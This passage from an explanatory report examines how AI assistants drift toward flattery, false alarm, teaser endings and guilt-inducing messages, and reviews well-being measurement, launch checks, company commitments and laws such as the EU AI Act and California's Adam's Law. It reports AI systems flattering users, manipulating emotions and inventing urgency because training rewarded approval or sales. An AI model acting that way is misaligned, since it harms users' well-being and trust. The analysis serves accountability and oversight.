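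A company could also ask users what kind of replies they want, but some would sincerely ask for hostility towards the other side, as with Twitter feeds ranked by stated preference. Asking something more specific might work better, such as whether a reply from the day before made the problem seem worse than it was.

### Measuring well-being

Hindsight about one purchase still covers a fairly short period. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers should consider how months of use affect people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of control. They point out that companies with recommender systems already tried to look beyond clicks, but mostly settled on retention and continued engagement as measures of long-term value.

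Anderson and colleagues describe several ways to build a better signal. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as keeping sympathy separate from agreement. This gives developers plenty of data, but someone first has to show that those features help people. A harder option is to build a model that predicts from part of a conversation how the user will fare. The hardest is to follow up with users and compare whole conversations by how much regret or clarity resulted. Existing questionnaires for this include the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

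Follow-up surveys need very large samples to detect small effects. If an alarming version of an assistant lowered well-being by 0.02 standard deviations, a company would need about 39,000 completed surveys per version to detect this reliably. At a 5% response rate, it would have to invite nearly 800,000 people per version. A company with a billion users can do that occasionally, but not for every small model change, and the people who reply may not be typical.

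Even a survey that large, with users randomly assigned to versions, would show only that one version is worse for people than another, not which of the thousands of sentences a person read was responsible.

Asking people about their well-being for months could also become intrusive, and an assistant that optimizes for what is good for them may seem patronising. To address both objections, Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode that collects minimal data, in which the assistant briefly explains why it disagrees and the user can overrule it. This answers much of the complaint about paternalism, but it limits the benefit, because people who enjoy a flattering assistant may be the least likely to switch to one that challenges them.

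They also suggest that such a mode should detect patterns across a conversation, such as growing distress or repeated requests for reassurance. The assistant could then slow down, mention the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help. This seems promising because each reply to a frightened user can look reasonable while the conversation as a whole makes the fear worse.

### Launch checks and product rules

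A company can refuse to release a model that fails a test, however the model was trained. After withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's personality or behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

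The power to block matters because good numbers from users can otherwise outweigh testers' doubts, as they did in April 2025. But a check for sycophancy may not catch other forms of escalation. ChatGPT's teaser endings appeared almost a year after OpenAI made this commitment. If they came from a change to the system prompt, as the best evidence suggests, a check run only on new models would have missed them. Anderson and colleagues recommend running the same well-being tests after every major update, and running them after changes to the system prompt would make sense too.

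A system prompt can also reduce escalation. Naveed and Fain found that assistants praised a piece of work more when the user said they liked it, but a version instructed to be objective did this much less than the others. Such instructions are very easy to try, but users liked the most accurate version less, so a company that chose prompts by user approval would probably reject it. Anderson and colleagues doubt that product changes are enough by themselves, because the model's training still rewards approval.

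Published rules for a model's behaviour give outsiders something to test the model against, but they don't guarantee that it will follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a similar document, discourages flattery and says that Claude shouldn't encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's interest.

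Separating ads from answers removes one commercial reason to change an answer's tone, and the bookselling experiment suggests this works reasonably well. But the company still has a reason to want more conversations. It also has to keep advertising results out of training and out of its decisions about which model to release.

The four largest American providers have made rather different commitments, and outsiders can check only some of them.

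| Company | What it has put in writing | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ads don't influence answers; it doesn't optimize for time spent; bad behaviour can block a launch | Whether answers change when ads appear, but not which measures decided a launch |
| Anthropic | Claude has no ads; it shouldn't encourage unhealthy reliance | Whether ads appear and how Claude writes, but not how the company uses retention data |
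| Google | Guidelines for the Gemini app rule out factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances | Whether answers are accurate, but not what Google rewards |
| Meta | Its researchers recommend separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety before a release | How the assistant writes, but not whether Meta runs the checks |

Google's rule would cover a reply that invents a danger, but not one that dwells on a real, very unlikely danger. Meta's entry comes from a research paper by Han and colleagues, which doesn't bind the company. OpenAI's promise about time spent doesn't cover return visits.

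Researchers could test the promise about ads by asking ChatGPT the same questions from accounts with and without ads and comparing the tone. Differences wouldn't be conclusive, since free and paid plans may use different models. Outsiders mostly have to trust the company's promises about training. Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose whether each mode of an assistant is optimized for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. Auditors could then at least compare the stated goal with the assistant's behaviour.

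### What the law covers

Lawmakers have mostly regulated manipulation, companion chatbots and dishonest selling. A general assistant whose tone drifted because of a badly chosen reward doesn't clearly fall into any of these categories. The table shows each law's status as of December 2026.

| Law | Status | Main protection | Does it reach unintended drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Ban in force since February 2025 | Bans harmful manipulation | Perhaps, if the harm is significant |
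| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure that a chatbot is AI; procedures for suicide risk | It has no general rule on tone |
| California's Adam's Law | Signed in September 2026; main duties start in July 2027 | Protects children from flattery, clinging and overuse | Yes for those, but it doesn't name alarm |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Disclosure that a companion is AI; procedures for suicide risk | It has no general rule on tone |
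| Consumer law | Long established | Bans false claims that push people to buy | Mainly when something is for sale |

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, and according to the Act's introductory text, the company need not have intended the harm. Regulators therefore have a reasonable argument against a company whose training accidentally produced a manipulative assistant, though the company could reply that nobody used the technique purposefully. Most escalation would probably fall short of significant harm. An evening of needless worry about a headache is unpleasant, but far less serious than being talked into refusing treatment.

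California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says this definition probably includes some general assistants, because it depends on what a chatbot can do rather than what its maker designed it for. The definition excludes customer service bots, so it would not cover a shop's chatbot that invents a deadline. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

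SB 243 requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is AI if they might reasonably think it is human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Injured users can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law. These rules may help in a crisis, but a company can follow all of them and still offer an assistant that flatters or frightens people. A California Legislature analysis of SB 243 described chatbots that try to make inactive users feel guilty with messages such as "I miss you," but the law does not ban such messages.

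Adam's Law goes much further, but only for users under 18. Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The text of the law, published by CalMatters (2026), lists fourteen kinds of behaviour that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent. Several match forms of escalation closely:

- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that they need to return often
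- claiming to have emotions, or to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- giving praise or flattery out of proportion to the context
- asking for purchases as a way to keep the relationship going

The law also requires default settings that turn off notifications and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Session limits reduce what a company can gain from teasers and guilt, because a child who has to stop after an hour can't be persuaded to stay for another.

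None of the fourteen items names false alarm or urgency. A severe case might still count as psychological harm, which companies must assess before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. It isn't clear that an edit to a system prompt would count as a substantial modification, even though such an edit can change an assistant's tone overnight.

The law doesn't require proof that a company intended these behaviours, so it can cover ones that developed by accident. An earlier draft defined sycophancy as validating users "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That would have been harder to enforce, because proving it would often have required a company's internal data. The final wording about flattery can be checked by reading a conversation, but it is narrower, because an assistant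 that makes an angry teenager angrier by agreeing with them may not have praised them.

Adam's Law is also meant to protect useful warnings. It expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe situations. But it restricts attempts to diagnose or treat a child's health problems, so a cautious company might have its assistant say as little as possible about symptoms. The assistant could still tell a child with a sudden, severe headache to get help immediately, and a good compliance test should check that it does.

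By 2029, companies covered by the law will need independent audits, and auditors will have access to the documents they reasonably need. The public will see only a high-level summary, but the audits are one of the few ways anyone outside a company might learn how it tested a chatbot's effects on users.

New York's law covers AI companions that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personal conversations, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Companies must have procedures for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* adds that companies must remind users at the start of each conversation, and at least every three hours, that they are talking to AI. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue. Nearly all users of companion chatbots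 already know they are talking to AI, so the reminders probably do little about clingy or guilt-inducing messages. A New York State Senate bill would go further by banning companion features that it classifies as unsafe for minors.

Consumer law deals with false urgency most directly. EU rules on unfair commercial practices forbid sellers from rushing people into buying by falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices without proving intent to deceive. If an assistant that sells hotel rooms invents a shortage because training rewarded bookings, the seller can't excuse itself by saying that nobody told the model to lie.

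These rules are harder to apply when nothing is for sale. An assistant that exaggerates the danger of a headache and then keeps talking hasn't made a false claim about a product. Regulators may try to extend the law to such cases. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter to major AI developers in which 42 state attorneys general called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns". If courts agree, an assistant's tone could become a consumer protection issue even when the assistant isn't selling anything.
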